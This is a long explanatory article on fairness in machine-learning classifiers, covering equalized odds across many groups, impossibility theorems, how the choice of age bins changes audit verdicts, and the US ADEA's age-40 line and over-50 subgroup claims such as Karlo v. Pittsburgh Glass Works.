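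Adding a group, even a sixtieth, reduces accuracy only if its ROC curve falls below every existing group's curve at some false positive rate. Different groups can be the weakest at different false positive rates. Suppose one group reaches true positive rates of 0.5 and 0.95 at false positive rates of 0.1 and 0.5, and another reaches 0.6 and 0.8. The two can share only true positive rates of 0.5 and 0.8, a combination worse than either group's own curve. A classifier adjusted in this way therefore performs no better than the weakest group and often worse, as Tang and Zhang found.

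Hardt and colleagues proved that adjusting the best unconstrained score for each group gives the best possible classifier under equalized odds, so a more sophisticated training method does not help when that score is exact.

### The levelling-down objection

In the example, strict equality removes 490 qualified people and gives the smallest group nothing. Derek Parfit and other moral philosophers use the term *levelling down* for reaching equality by harming the better-off group without helping the other. They have used such cases to argue against the view that equality is all that matters. If it were, a world in which everyone is equally badly off would be better than one in which some people are well off and nobody is worse off.

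*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) applies this objection to classifiers, arguing that researchers adopted strict egalitarianism by default and that enforcing group fairness on that basis does avoidable harm to everyone involved. Egalitarians can answer that levelling down improves equality even though it makes the situation worse overall. That answer defends equality as a value but gives an employer no reason to turn away the 490 people.

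The simplest of several practical ways to change the constraint is to allow a tolerance. If rates may differ by 0.05, the smallest group's false positive rate can rise to 0.15, where its true positive rate is 0.34. The larger groups can then keep a true positive rate of 0.39, and the employer regains 87 of the 490 people. Regaining all of them takes a tolerance of 0.28, which hardly constrains the classifier. A tolerance works much better when the groups' ROC curves are close together. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, allowing a gap of 0.05 put every group back on the boundary of its own ROC region, with no randomization.

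An employer can also make the lowest true positive rate as high as possible instead of equalizing the rates. At a false positive rate of 0.1, the smallest group then has a true positive rate of 0.3 and the others 0.8, and no group is made worse off. The smallest group does better only if the employer accepts more unqualified people from it or improves its predictions. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes keeping equality as the aim but adding a baseline for each group, so that the better-off group's rate cannot simply be lowered to match the others. A baseline of 0.8 for the larger groups would rule out the strictly equal solution here.

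Hardt and his co-authors defend the strict constraint because it shifts the burden of bad predictions from the group that the score predicts badly to the decision maker, who then has a reason to collect better features and data. This incentive can be strong. In the example, if better information raised the smallest group's true positive rate from 0.3 to 0.5, the employer could select 200 more qualified people, 196 of them from the larger groups. The argument holds only if better information exists and the employer can't escape the constraint, for example by leaving the small group out of the comparison.

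### Four groups compared with two

Experiments that change only the number of groups are rare. Cruz and Hardt ran one as part of the study of group thresholds described earlier. They trained 50 versions of each of 20 combinations of standard learning algorithms and fairness methods, or 1,000 models per scenario. With 11 scenarios on six datasets, this came to 11,000 models. The main tests used four racial groups (White, Black, Asian and Other), and a second set used only the White and Black groups.

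Models trained with different fairness methods are hard to compare, because one may be more accurate and another fairer. Cruz and Hardt therefore "unprocessed" every model, including those trained to be fair, by choosing the group thresholds that made it most accurate with no fairness constraint. This showed how good each model's underlying scores were. They then took the model with the best scores and set new group thresholds for it at each tolerance, in steps of 0.01.

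When predicting income, the most accurate unconstrained model violated equalized odds by 0.38 with four groups and by 0.16 with two. The violation is the largest gap in either error rate between any two groups. Four groups form six pairs and two groups form only one, so adding groups can't shrink the largest gap for a given classifier. The income dataset has 1.6 million rows, so the difference is unlikely to be mostly noise. A classifier with a larger violation needs more correction to become fair, but the size of the violation doesn't determine how much accuracy is lost. The earlier finding in favour of group thresholds also held in the two-group tests.

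### Several criteria at once

Adding fairness criteria can reduce accuracy far more than adding groups. Jiang and Dobriban's method imposes several criteria together. It computes each group's ROC region, searches for one operating point per group so that all the criteria hold within their tolerances, and randomizes some of the original classifier's decisions to reach those points.

They tested it with two groups on COMPAS, which contains risk scores that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and with five groups on ACSIncome, which contains US census data for predicting income. They required four rates to match across groups within 0.05: the selection rate, the true positive rate, the false positive rate and the share of those selected who are qualified (predictive parity). For comparison, they ran Xian and Zhao's method on one criterion at a time.

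| Dataset | Groups | Accuracy, no constraint | Accuracy, demographic parity only | Accuracy, equalized odds only | Accuracy, four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 2 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| ACSIncome | 5 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

Targeting any one criterion lowered accuracy by about a percentage point, even with five groups, but those runs left gaps of 0.06 to 0.09 in that criterion. Targeting all four together lowered accuracy by 7 points with two groups and 10 points with five. The datasets differ in so many ways that the extra 3 points can't be attributed to the extra groups. A better algorithm can't recover much of the loss either. Even when Jiang and Dobriban chose the operating points using the test data, which isn't possible in practice, accuracy was only 0.62 on COMPAS and 0.69 on ACSIncome.

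Accuracy fell further when Jiang and Dobriban required a different combination of criteria across the five groups, namely equal true positive rates, predictive parity and equal false omission rates. The false omission rate is the share of rejected people who were qualified. At a tolerance of 0.05, they often found no operating points that met all three requirements. At 0.10 they found some, but accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.57. The resulting classifier's selection rates differed by 0.48 between groups and its false positive rates by 0.57, which were much larger gaps than the original classifier had.

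The same fairness criterion can also be harder to meet on one dataset than on another. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that, for one model on the Student dataset, the equalized odds constraint reduced the gap in error rates by 64 per cent, while the demographic parity constraint reduced the gap in selection rates by 9 per cent. For another model on a US survey of medical spending, the reductions were 12 per cent and 81 per cent respectively.

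### What the impossibility results rule out

The best-known results on combining criteria grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts that ProPublica found in 2016 that the system labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan then proved that a score cannot be fair in both senses when the groups' base rates differ, unless it predicts perfectly.

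Matsui Smola and Smola give a general version for scores. If two groups have different base rates, then:

- a score with the same distribution in both groups, and also the same distribution among the qualified members of both and among the unqualified members of both, carries no information about who is qualified;
- a score that satisfies the second of these conditions and is calibrated in both groups must be perfect;
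- no score has the same distribution in both groups and is calibrated in both.

Arithmetic explains the result about calibration and equal error rates. Suppose two groups have base rates of 0.3 and 0.1. Let u be the average score of qualified people and v the average score of unqualified people, and assume each average is the same in both groups. A calibrated score must average to the base rate in each group, so 0.3u + 0.7v = 0.3 and 0.1u + 0.9v = 0.1. Subtracting gives 0.2(u − v) = 0.2, so u − v = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every qualified person must score 1 and every unqualified person 0.

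These theorems do not rule out any single criterion, whatever the number of groups. They do not apply to the employer's five groups, which all have a base rate of 10 per cent. They also concern exact equality, and criteria that conflict when they must hold exactly can sometimes be met together within a tolerance.

The amount of room depends on how much the base rates differ. The next table compares a group with a base rate of 0.10 to one with a higher base rate. Both have a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1, so equalized odds holds exactly.

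| Base rate of the second group | Gap in selection rates | Gap in the qualified share of those selected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.014 | 0.051 |
| 0.15 | 0.035 | 0.115 |
| 0.30 | 0.140 | 0.304 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, the classifier also satisfies demographic parity in the first two rows. It fails predictive parity in all three rows because, when few people are qualified, a small difference in base rates has a large effect on the share of selected people who are qualified. With many groups, the relevant figure is the largest difference in base rates between any two groups, which adding a group can never reduce.

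Researchers disagree about how achievable approximate fairness is. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) argues that allowing a small margin between groups leaves many models with similar false negative rates, false positive rates and predictive values, even when base rates differ moderately. Jiang and Dobriban object that this result assumes classifiers can assign any labels to the people in the test set, while real features may not distinguish people well enough to produce those labels. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) also finds a limit, proving that a classifier can come close to meeting calibration and two error-rate constraints only if it is close to perfect. This requirement weakens smoothly as the constraints loosen.

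The experimental evidence is also mixed. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for meeting demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity with small violations, and reports gains on all three with little loss of performance. When Jiang and Dobriban tested that method on COMPAS with a tolerance of 0.05, it left a gap of 0.26 in selection rates, compared with 0.28 for the original classifier. The two teams define their criteria somewhat differently, which may explain part of the disagreement.

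A fairness criterion can be impossible to satisfy even on its own. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, require every group to have the same share of qualified people among those selected, and the same share among those rejected. In any group, a useful classifier's share among those selected must be above the base rate, and its share among those rejected below it. The common share among those selected must therefore exceed the highest base rate of any group. If 60 per cent of one group are qualified and nobody in another group has a calibrated score above 0.5, no classifier can meet the requirement while selecting some members and rejecting others in both groups.

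With two groups, the loss of accuracy can be small. On US credit scores for white and Black borrowers, Benger and Ligett's best fair classifier had an accuracy of 0.868, against 0.882 without the fairness constraint. In the Californian part of ACSIncome, with men and women as the groups, accuracy fell from 0.819 to 0.817. The credit example also involved some levelling down, as the share of rejected applicants who would have repaid rose from 0.20 to 0.23 in the white group and from 0.13 to 0.23 in the Black group.

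As with equalized odds, each group has its own region of attainable points, and a fair classifier needs a point that lies in all of them. Under equalized odds the regions always share the diagonal, so a lottery with the same odds for everyone is always available. Benger and Ligett's regions may have no point in common, and each added group makes that more likely. For more than two groups, Benger and Ligett suggest looking for rules that minimize the differences between groups, even where equality is impossible.

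## How age bins change the verdict on a classifier

Age is a number, so someone must choose where each age group begins and ends before comparing selection rates. That choice can change the result of a fairness test even when no applicant's outcome changes.

Suppose an employer has equal numbers of applicants in their twenties, thirties, forties and fifties, and selects 20, 40, 40 and 20 per cent of each group respectively. If an auditor splits the applicants at 40, both sides have a selection rate of 30 per cent, which satisfies demographic parity exactly. Splitting them at 30 gives a rate of 20 per cent for the younger group and 33 per cent for the older one, and comparing the four decades gives a largest gap of 20 percentage points. The table adds other groupings and assumes that ages are evenly spread within each decade.

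| Age groups | Selection rates (%) | Largest gap (points) | Lowest rate ÷ highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40; 40 and over | 30, 30 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Under 35; 35 and over | 26.7, 32 | 5.3 | 0.83 |
| Under 30; 30 and over | 20, 33.3 | 13.3 | 0.60 |
| Three bins of equal width | 25, 40, 25 | 15 | 0.63 |
| Four decades | 20, 40, 40, 20 | 20 | 0.50 |

The classifier is the same in every row. The four-fifths rule covers race, sex and ethnic groups, not age. If the employer applied the same ratio to age, the classifier would pass with a split at 35 or 40 and fail with the other three groupings. With the split at 35, it would pass the ratio test but narrowly fail a tolerance of 0.05.

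A bin's selection rate is the average of the rates at the ages inside it, so it lies between the lowest and the highest of them. Merging neighbouring bins therefore never widens the largest gap in a population. Here no single boundary shows the full gap, because the two badly treated decades are at opposite ends of the age range and one of them always shares a bin with people who did well. The largest gap a single boundary can show is 13.3 points, with the boundary at 30 or at 50.

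### Where to put the boundaries

*Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) lists the grouping of people as one of ten open points that society must settle before a demand for "fair algorithms" has a definite meaning. For age, this means deciding whether every year should be its own group or whether three classes are enough, such as under 30, 30 to 60 and over 60. It also means deciding whether to base the boundaries on the distribution of ages in the data or on common knowledge of how society divides people by age. The paper points out that a lender could treat the under-30s and the over-60s alike on average while people aged 20 to 25 fare much worse than people aged 60 to 65.

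When the boundaries come from the data, the auditor can give every bin the same width or the same number of people. Suppose the 10,000 applicants in the earlier example include 6,000 in their twenties, 2,000 in their thirties, 1,200 in their forties, 600 in their fifties and 200 in their sixties. Equal-width binning gives one bin per decade. Equal-population binning puts 2,000 people in each of five bins, so three bins split the twenties, one covers the thirties and the last runs from 40 to 69.

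If the employer selects nobody over 60 and 17 per cent of everyone else, the equal-width bins show a gap of 17 points. With equal-population bins, the oldest bin has a selection rate of 15.3 per cent, which is 1.7 points below the others and passes every common test. Equal-population bins are more precise, since every bin's selection rate has the same standard error, while the rate for the smallest decade has one about three times as large. But their boundaries move whenever the applicants change, which makes it hard to compare one year's audit with the next.

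### Wide bins and narrow bins

A wide age bin can hide a disparity by averaging affected ages with unaffected ones, and a narrow bin may hold too few people to measure it. Suppose the 10,000 applicants are spread evenly over ages 20 to 69, so that there are 200 for each year of age. The employer selects 7 per cent of those aged 20 to 24 and 17 per cent of the rest. The table compares the bin that contains the youngest applicants with an unaffected bin of the same width. The standard error is for the gap between two bins that both have selection rates of about 17 per cent.

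| Bin width | Number of bins | Gap (points) | Standard error of the gap (points) | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 2.7 |
| 10 years | 5 | 5 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| 5 years | 10 | 10 | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| 1 year | 50 | 10 | 3.8 | 2.7 |

Halving the width of a wide bin doubles the gap but raises the noise by a factor of only about 1.4, so the disparity becomes easier to detect. Once the bins are as narrow as the affected age band, narrowing them further adds noise without increasing the gap. Single-year bins are no better than two 25-year bins at detecting this disparity, and the largest of their many noisy gaps tends to overstate the true one.

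The best bin width is the width of the affected age range, which the auditor doesn't know in advance. The bin boundaries also have to line up with that range. If the employer disadvantaged people aged 22 to 26 instead, five-year bins starting at 20 would split them between two bins, with gaps of 6 and 4 points.

Testing equalized odds requires wider age bins than testing demographic parity, because true positive rates are estimated only from qualified applicants, who make up a tenth of the pool. With a true positive rate of 0.8, the standard error of the gap between two bins is 5.7 percentage points for five-year bins and 12.6 points for single-year bins.

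### The cut at 25 in the German credit data

Researchers have mostly avoided these choices by using one age boundary. The best-known case is the German credit dataset, which covers 1,000 bank account holders, each labelled a good or a bad credit risk. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) counts 190 people aged 25 or under and 810 older people. In the younger group, 42.1 per cent are labelled bad risks, compared with 27.2 per cent in the older group. The gap of 14.9 points has a standard error of about 3.9 points, mostly because there are so few young people.

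The cut at 25 goes back to a 2009 paper by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, *Classifying without discriminating*. AIF360, IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, splits the dataset at 25 by default and credits that paper. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) reports that Kamiran and Calders chose 25 because the gap between younger and older people was largest there. They needed two groups because they measured discrimination as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes, a definition they give in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (2011). Any numerical attribute therefore has to be turned into a yes-or-no one, and the same paper splits US communities in two at a Black population share of 0.06.

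Later studies applied the boundary of 25 to data that had not been used to choose it. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* uses it on seven credit datasets, including one from the UK and one from the Benelux countries. The younger group makes up 20 per cent of the UK applicants but only 2 per cent of another dataset with 150,000 people. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) uses loan records from a Romanian bank, in which age was the variable most strongly related to default. A statistical analysis suggested a split at 23, but the researchers kept 25 to compare their results with those of other studies.

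Even on the German data, papers that appear to use the same age boundary can differ. The dataset survey and AIF360 put 25-year-olds in the younger group, while the paper with the Romanian data puts them in the older one. *Debiasing Credit Scoring using Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021) treats everyone under 25 or over 60 as the protected group. If lenders treat the young badly and the old well, pooling them averages the two effects. *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* (2013) treats older people as the protected group, with the cut-off at 50. A 24-year-old customer of the same bank is therefore in the protected group in some of these papers and in the comparison group in others.

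Small groups also make the results unstable. In *FFB*, a benchmark of fairness methods, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary model on ten random splits of the German data into training and test sets. With the age boundary that divides people into groups of 190 and 810, the gap in selection rates averaged 12.2 points, with a standard deviation of 6.0. Two research teams using the same boundary and type of model could easily report gaps of 6 and 18 points.

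### Age groups in other datasets

The COMPAS data divide 7,214 criminal defendants into three age groups, with 1,529 under 25, 4,109 between 25 and 45, and 1,576 over 45. Yuan and Wang (2024), in *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems*, compared each group with everyone else. With a tolerance of 0.2, they concluded that the system treated the middle group fairly and the other two worse. The under-25s had a higher false positive rate.

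Comparing the middle group with everyone else may explain why it looks fair. Suppose the system labelled 50 per cent of the youngest group as risky, 35 per cent of the middle group and 20 per cent of the oldest. The youngest and oldest groups are almost equal in size, so their pooled rate is 34.8 per cent. The middle group then appears to have near-perfect parity, even though the rates for the youngest and oldest differ by 30 points. Yuan and Wang also take the absolute value of each difference, so their finding that people over 45 fared worst could mean that the system labelled them risky too often or too rarely. Only labelling them risky too often would harm them.

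Researchers have divided the Adult census data by age in several ways. The 2013 paper on data publishing splits it at age 30. Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, use six bins: 17–25, 26–35, 36–45, 46–55, 56–65, and 66 and over. They chose broad bins because these hold enough people even at older ages, where the data are thin, and because the effect of age on decisions tends to change with career stage, from "youth" to "retired".

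Their test depends heavily on the bins. They ask a language model to write a program that decides, for example, whether a person is a credit risk. They then change each person's age bin, leave everything else the same, and count how many decisions change. If more than 10 per cent do, they call the program biased. The program receives age only as the name of a bin, so the test cannot detect unequal treatment of a 26-year-old and a 35-year-old in the same bin.

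Himmelreich and colleagues needed one rule for setting age groups in 20 datasets. Where a software library supplied age ranges for a dataset, they kept those ranges. Otherwise they grouped people by decade, provided that each decade had at least five people. In a dataset of law students, the two youngest decades each had fewer than five people, so the researchers merged them into one group aged 0 to 19. The age boundaries therefore differ between datasets. The heart disease data has a group for women over 54, while students are divided at 18 and bank customers at 24.

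A minimum of five people is enough to calculate a rate but too few to estimate it reliably. If an employer's true selection rate is 17 per cent, it has a 39 per cent chance (0.83⁵) of selecting none of five people. The minimum also applied to age alone, and groups that combine age with sex and race are smaller still. In Himmelreich and colleagues' tables, the Adult data include 4,256 white men in their fifties but only ten men in their sixties whose race is "other". The COMPAS data contain six Native American men aged 25 to 45, and one group in a US survey of young people consists of a single Hawaiian girl under 18.

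### Cuts chosen after seeing the results

Anyone who knows the selection rate at each age can often get the verdict they want by choosing the bins. In the example with four decades, an employer who wants to pass an audit can split the applicants at 40 and report perfect parity, while a critic can split them at 30 and report a ratio of 0.60. Fifty single years of age can be grouped into five consecutive bins in 211,876 ways.

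Choosing age bins after seeing the results can also make a disparity appear where none exists. Suppose a classifier treats all ages alike, and an auditor tests ten five-year bands, each with the usual 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If the auditor then reports only the worst band, a chance result can look like convincing evidence of a disparity.

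Kamiran and Calders's age cut has a milder version of this problem. They chose the age with the largest gap because they wanted data with a clear disparity on which to test methods for removing it. That gap probably overstates the difference between young and older people in the bank's records, because choosing the largest gap favours ages at which chance widened it.

An auditor can avoid this distortion by fixing the boundaries before looking at any results, or by choosing them on one half of the data and measuring the gap on the other half. Splitting the data reduces precision. With 500 people in each half of the German data, about 95 of them aged 25 or under, the standard error of the gap would rise from 3.9 to 5.5 points. An auditor can also publish the gap for every reasonable boundary. In the example with four decades, readers could then see that the verdict depended on the cut, with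 perfect parity at 40 and a 13-point gap at 30.

### Measures that need no bins

Statisticians can also measure the relationship between age and decisions directly, but ordinary correlation is a poor choice because it detects only straight-line relationships. In the example, selection rates rise and then fall symmetrically with age, so the correlation between age and selection is zero.

Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, use a stronger measure, the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi maximal correlation. It allows any transformation of the two variables and takes the highest correlation that results:

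maximal correlation = max over f and g of corr(f(age), g(decision)).

It is zero only if age and the decision are independent, and it is 1 if some function of age matches some function of the decision perfectly. For a yes-or-no decision the formula simplifies. Transforming a variable with two values only rescales it, so the choice of g doesn't matter, and the best f turns out to be s(age), the selection rate at each age. With r as the overall selection rate,

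maximal correlation = sqrt(Var(s(age)) / (r(1 − r))).

In the example, s is 0.2 or 0.4 with equal probability and r is 0.3, so the variance is 0.01 and the result is sqrt(0.01/0.21), or about 0.22.

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022) propose a simpler measure in *Generalized Demographic Parity for Group Fairness*. It is the average distance between the selection rate at a person's own age and the overall rate:

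generalized demographic parity = average of |s(age) − r|.

Each ten-year age bin in the example is 10 percentage points from the overall selection rate, so the average distance from that rate, weighted by group size, is 0.10. For two groups with shares p and 1 − p, this average equals 2p(1 − p) times the ordinary gap in selection rates.

Both measures weight each age by the number of people of that age, so a severe disparity against a small group can look minor. The next table shows both measures for the example with four decades and for the employer who selects nobody from the 200 applicants over 60 and 17 per cent of everyone else.

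| Case | Largest gap between groups | Maximal correlation | Generalized demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four decades at 20, 40, 40 and 20 per cent | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Nobody over 60, 17 per cent of the rest | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.007 |

The largest gap is almost as big in the second case, but generalized demographic parity is 15 times smaller. The two measures also each give a single number for all ages, so an auditor cannot tell which ages do badly or whether the old or the young are ahead. There is no established limit for either number, like the four-fifths rule for selection rates.

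Estimating either measure from data requires a choice much like the choice of bins. If every applicant's recorded age is different, for example because the data include dates of birth, some function of age matches the decisions perfectly, so the maximal correlation in the sample is 1 even if the decisions were coin flips. Mary and co-authors avoid this by smoothing, which spreads each data point over its neighbours when estimating the distribution of ages and predictions. For training, they penalize an upper bound on the maximal correlation that is easier to compute. Jiang, Han and colleagues offer one estimator with ordinary bins and one with "soft" groups, in which each person counts partly towards nearby ages. They prove that the soft version's error shrinks faster as the data grow.

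Smoothing assumes that selection rates change gradually with age. Suppose the rate drops from 40 to 20 per cent at exactly 50. With evenly spread ages and a smoothing width of five years, the estimated rate is 30 per cent at age 50 and still about 23 per cent at 55. Pension rules, seniority schemes and age limits commonly produce such sharp steps. A wide smoothing window blurs a step much as a wide bin does, while a narrow window preserves the step but leaves few people for estimating the rate at each age.

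The two measures also differ when applied to scores. Suppose everyone under 40 has a score of 0.5, while half of those aged 40 and over score 0.2 and the other half 0.8. The average score is 0.5 in both groups, so generalized demographic parity is zero. But an employer who selects everyone above 0.6 would choose half of the older group and nobody from the younger one. The maximal correlation is 1, because each score occurs in only one age group. Generalized demographic parity is therefore safer to use on final decisions than on scores that someone will later compare with a threshold.

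### Binning a feature so that its bins are balanced

Researchers also use "fair binning" to mean binning a feature other than the protected attribute. Asudeh, Asoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation*, consider an organization that replaces incomes with income brackets before it publishes a dataset. If poorer groups fill the lowest bracket, a model trained on the brackets can pick up that difference. Their method therefore looks for brackets in which each group has the same share as in the whole dataset.

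Their small example has 16 people in order of income, eight from each of two groups, "red" and "blue". With four brackets of four people, the lowest has three red people and one blue person. To find balanced brackets, the algorithm goes up the list and tracks the share of blue people so far. A boundary can go only where that share equals the overall share of one half, which is after the 6th, 8th, 12th and 14th person. Any two of these boundaries enclose a balanced bracket. The algorithm then picks the ones that make the brackets closest to equal in size, which gives brackets of 6, 2, 4 and 4 people.

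Exactly balanced bins often don't exist. Asudeh and colleagues binned the credit amounts in the German data and looked for bins with the same mix of men and women. No such bins existed in about a third of their runs, and the failure rate rose to nearly 60 per cent with more bins. In simulated data with more than two groups it approached 100 per cent, because a bin can end only at a point in the sorted list where every group's running share matches its overall share. When they allowed each group's share in a bin to differ from its overall share by up to 0.03, every run on the German data had a solution.

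To also test how the bins affect a model, they divided age, credit amount and loan duration into six bins each, with equal numbers of applicants per bin, and trained a model to predict which applicants were high risk. Women make up about 31 per cent of the dataset, but their share of the most unbalanced age bin differed from that by 25 points, so it was either about 56 per cent or about 6 per cent. Moving the boundaries to halve the imbalance in all three features reduced the gap in selection rates between men and women from 5.5 points to 0.5, and accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.70.

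The improvement is less impressive than it looks. About 70 per cent of the people in the dataset are low risk, so labelling everyone low risk would be about as accurate as any of these models and perfectly fair by demographic parity. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged applicants who are high risk with the share of high-risk applicants it flags, fell from 0.25 to 0.18. A smaller correction, to 60 per cent of the original imbalance, left a gap of 1.5 points and an F1 score of 0.26, so part of the improvement came without a drop in F1.

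Asudeh and colleagues acknowledge that balanced bins do not guarantee fair decisions. A classifier that uses only one perfectly balanced feature must select men and women at the same rate, but two balanced features can together reveal sex. For example, if half of the men are young with small loans and half are old with large ones, while half of the women are young with large loans and half are old with small ones, then age and loan size are each balanced, but together they identify everyone's sex.

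An auditor bins a protected attribute to expose differences in treatment, while a publisher balancing a feature chooses bins that carry no information about group membership. These aims conflict when age is both a feature and a protected attribute, as it is in the German data. In the example with four decades, moving an age boundary from 30 to 35 to balance the sexes would reduce the measured age gap from 13.3 to 5.3 points without changing who was selected. An auditor who receives only the published bins cannot undo this, so the publisher would need to keep the original ages for anyone checking fairness by age.

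## Whether an age boundary can be justified

An auditor who fixes the age bins before seeing any results can't tailor them to a verdict, but still has to explain why a bin ends at 40 and not at 41. A sceptic can argue that no explanation would be good enough. The argument has three premises:

- Two people born a day apart do not differ in any way that matters morally.
- Every age boundary separates some people born a day apart.
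- The boundary of a protected group should mark a moral difference between the people on either side of it.

If all three are true, no age boundary defines a protected group, and a demand for parity across age bins has no basis.

Few people would deny that two people born a day apart have no relevant differences, apart from any that an age boundary itself creates. For example, one may be able to draw a pension when the other can't, but that difference can't explain why the pension age is where it is.

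The premise that every boundary separates near neighbours is also true, but other protected groups have the same problem. Regoli and colleagues point out that multiracial people come from several racial groupings, and that gender categories face similar criticism. If hard cases at the boundary were enough reason to abolish a protected group, age would not be the only group abolished.

An age boundary doesn't have to mark a moral difference between the people just on either side of it. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour exists because fast driving is more dangerous than slow driving and because drivers and police need one number. It doesn't imply that driving at 51 is wicked. Small differences also add up. Suppose an employer's selection rate falls steadily from 30 per cent at age 30 to 10 per cent at age 70. The rate drops by about 0.0014 percentage points per day of age, so people born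 a day apart have almost the same chance of selection, but a 70-year-old has a third of a 30-year-old's chance.

In this case it doesn't matter where the boundary falls either, because the gap between the two groups' rates is always 10 points if the applicants' ages are evenly spread. A boundary at 45 gives rates of 26.25 per cent for the younger group and 16.25 per cent for the older one. A boundary at 50 gives 25 and 15, and one at 60 gives 22.5 and 12.5.

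This reply justifies having a boundary, but not every choice of boundary. If moving the boundary changes the verdict, as it did for the employer who passed with a split at 40 and failed with one at 30, the auditor can't say that its exact location is unimportant. A boundary is easiest to defend when it was chosen for reasons independent of the results and moving it a few years doesn't change the verdict.

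### The line at 40 in US law

The US Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 (ADEA) protects workers aged 40 and over, so a worker one day short of 40 has no claim under it. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, by contrast, protects people of every race and both sexes.

Only workers aged 40 or over can sue under the Act, but a court need not compare them with workers under 40. In *O'Connor v. Consolidated Coin Caterers* (1996), an employer had fired a 56-year-old and hired a younger replacement who was also in the protected age range. The Supreme Court held that the replacement's protected status was irrelevant, because the Act bans discrimination based on age, not discrimination against people aged 40 or over as a class. In *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004), the Court held that the Act protects only relatively old workers from treatment that favours relatively young ones. A 45-year-old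 who loses out to a 60-year-old because of age therefore has no claim.

Workers can also bring a disparate impact claim, which challenges a neutral policy that harms older people without intent to discriminate. They must identify the specific policy and show that it caused a significant disparity by age. The employer can defend the policy by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to prove than the "business necessity" that Title VII requires. The Supreme Court justified this lighter burden by reasoning that age, unlike race, is fairly often relevant to a person's ability to do a job.

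### Claims by workers over 50

If the law compares only workers under 40 with workers over 40, an employer's good treatment of people in their forties can hide its bad treatment of people in their fifties. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees lays off 10 per cent of the 500 under 40, 4 per cent of the 250 in their forties and 16 per cent of the 250 aged 50 or over. The layoff rate is 10 per cent on both sides of 40, but it is 8 per cent for workers under 50 and 16 per cent for those aged 50 or over.

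Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the second comparison can support a claim. The leading case in favour is the Third Circuit's *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works, LLC* (2017). The company, an automotive glass maker, dismissed about 100 salaried employees in March 2009, letting the directors of individual units choose whom to dismiss without written guidelines. Several dismissed workers over 50 sued, and the court allowed a claim based on the over-50s alone. It relied on *O'Connor* and on a Title VII case in which the Supreme Court refused to let an employer excuse a discriminatory test by pointing to good results for the group overall. It added that requiring the comparison to be made at 40 would most harm the oldest workers, because an impact on people in their seventies is the easiest to hide in an average.

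The Second Circuit had rejected such claims in 1989, the Sixth in a non-precedential opinion of 1991 and the Eighth in 1999. They mainly objected to the number of comparisons. The Second Circuit feared that any plaintiff could take their own age as the lower end of a subgroup. The Eighth Circuit warned that employers would have to achieve parity among a "virtually infinite number of age subgroups" and would start considering age when choosing whom to lay off.

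The Third Circuit answered that a disparity alone never creates liability, and that judges can exclude manipulated statistics. An expert can test whether a result holds at several age breaks and whether the breaks have a justification independent of the data, or can treat age as continuous instead of grouping workers. The court also accepted a limit that the plaintiffs and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had included in their case. A subgroup may have a lower age limit but not an upper one, so "50 and over" is allowed and "50 to 55" is not. Under *Cline*, a claim that workers aged 50 to 55 suffered for being old would fail if the oldest workers did well.

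That restriction greatly reduces the number of comparisons. Counting age in whole years, there are 31 possible lower limits from 40 to 70, but 496 possible bands of consecutive ages. Exact parity at all 31 limits is the same as parity across 32 bins (everyone under 40, each year from 40 to 69, and everyone 70 or over), which takes 31 equalities. The law requires less, because it prohibits only significant disparities that disfavour older workers and have no reasonable explanation.

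More comparisons also produce more false alarms. In *Karlo* the employer's expert wanted to apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests. The workers' expert had tested five age groups, so the threshold would have been 0.01, and his results would not have met it. He replied that he had tested a few logical age steps rather than searching for a significant result, and that nearly all his tests showed effects in the same direction. The trial judge called the method "data-snooping" and excluded the evidence. The appeals court found this too strict and sent the question back, because a missing correction usually affects how much weight evidence deserves, not whether a jury may hear it.

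The table shows how large a gap must be, in standard errors, to pass the corrected threshold.

| Comparisons allowed | Number | Threshold | Gap needed (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, at 40 | 1 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| The groups tested in *Karlo* | 5 | 0.01 | 2.6 |
| Every lower limit from 40 to 70 | 31 | 0.0016 | 3.2 |
| Every band of ages from 40 to 70 | 496 | 0.0001 | 3.9 |

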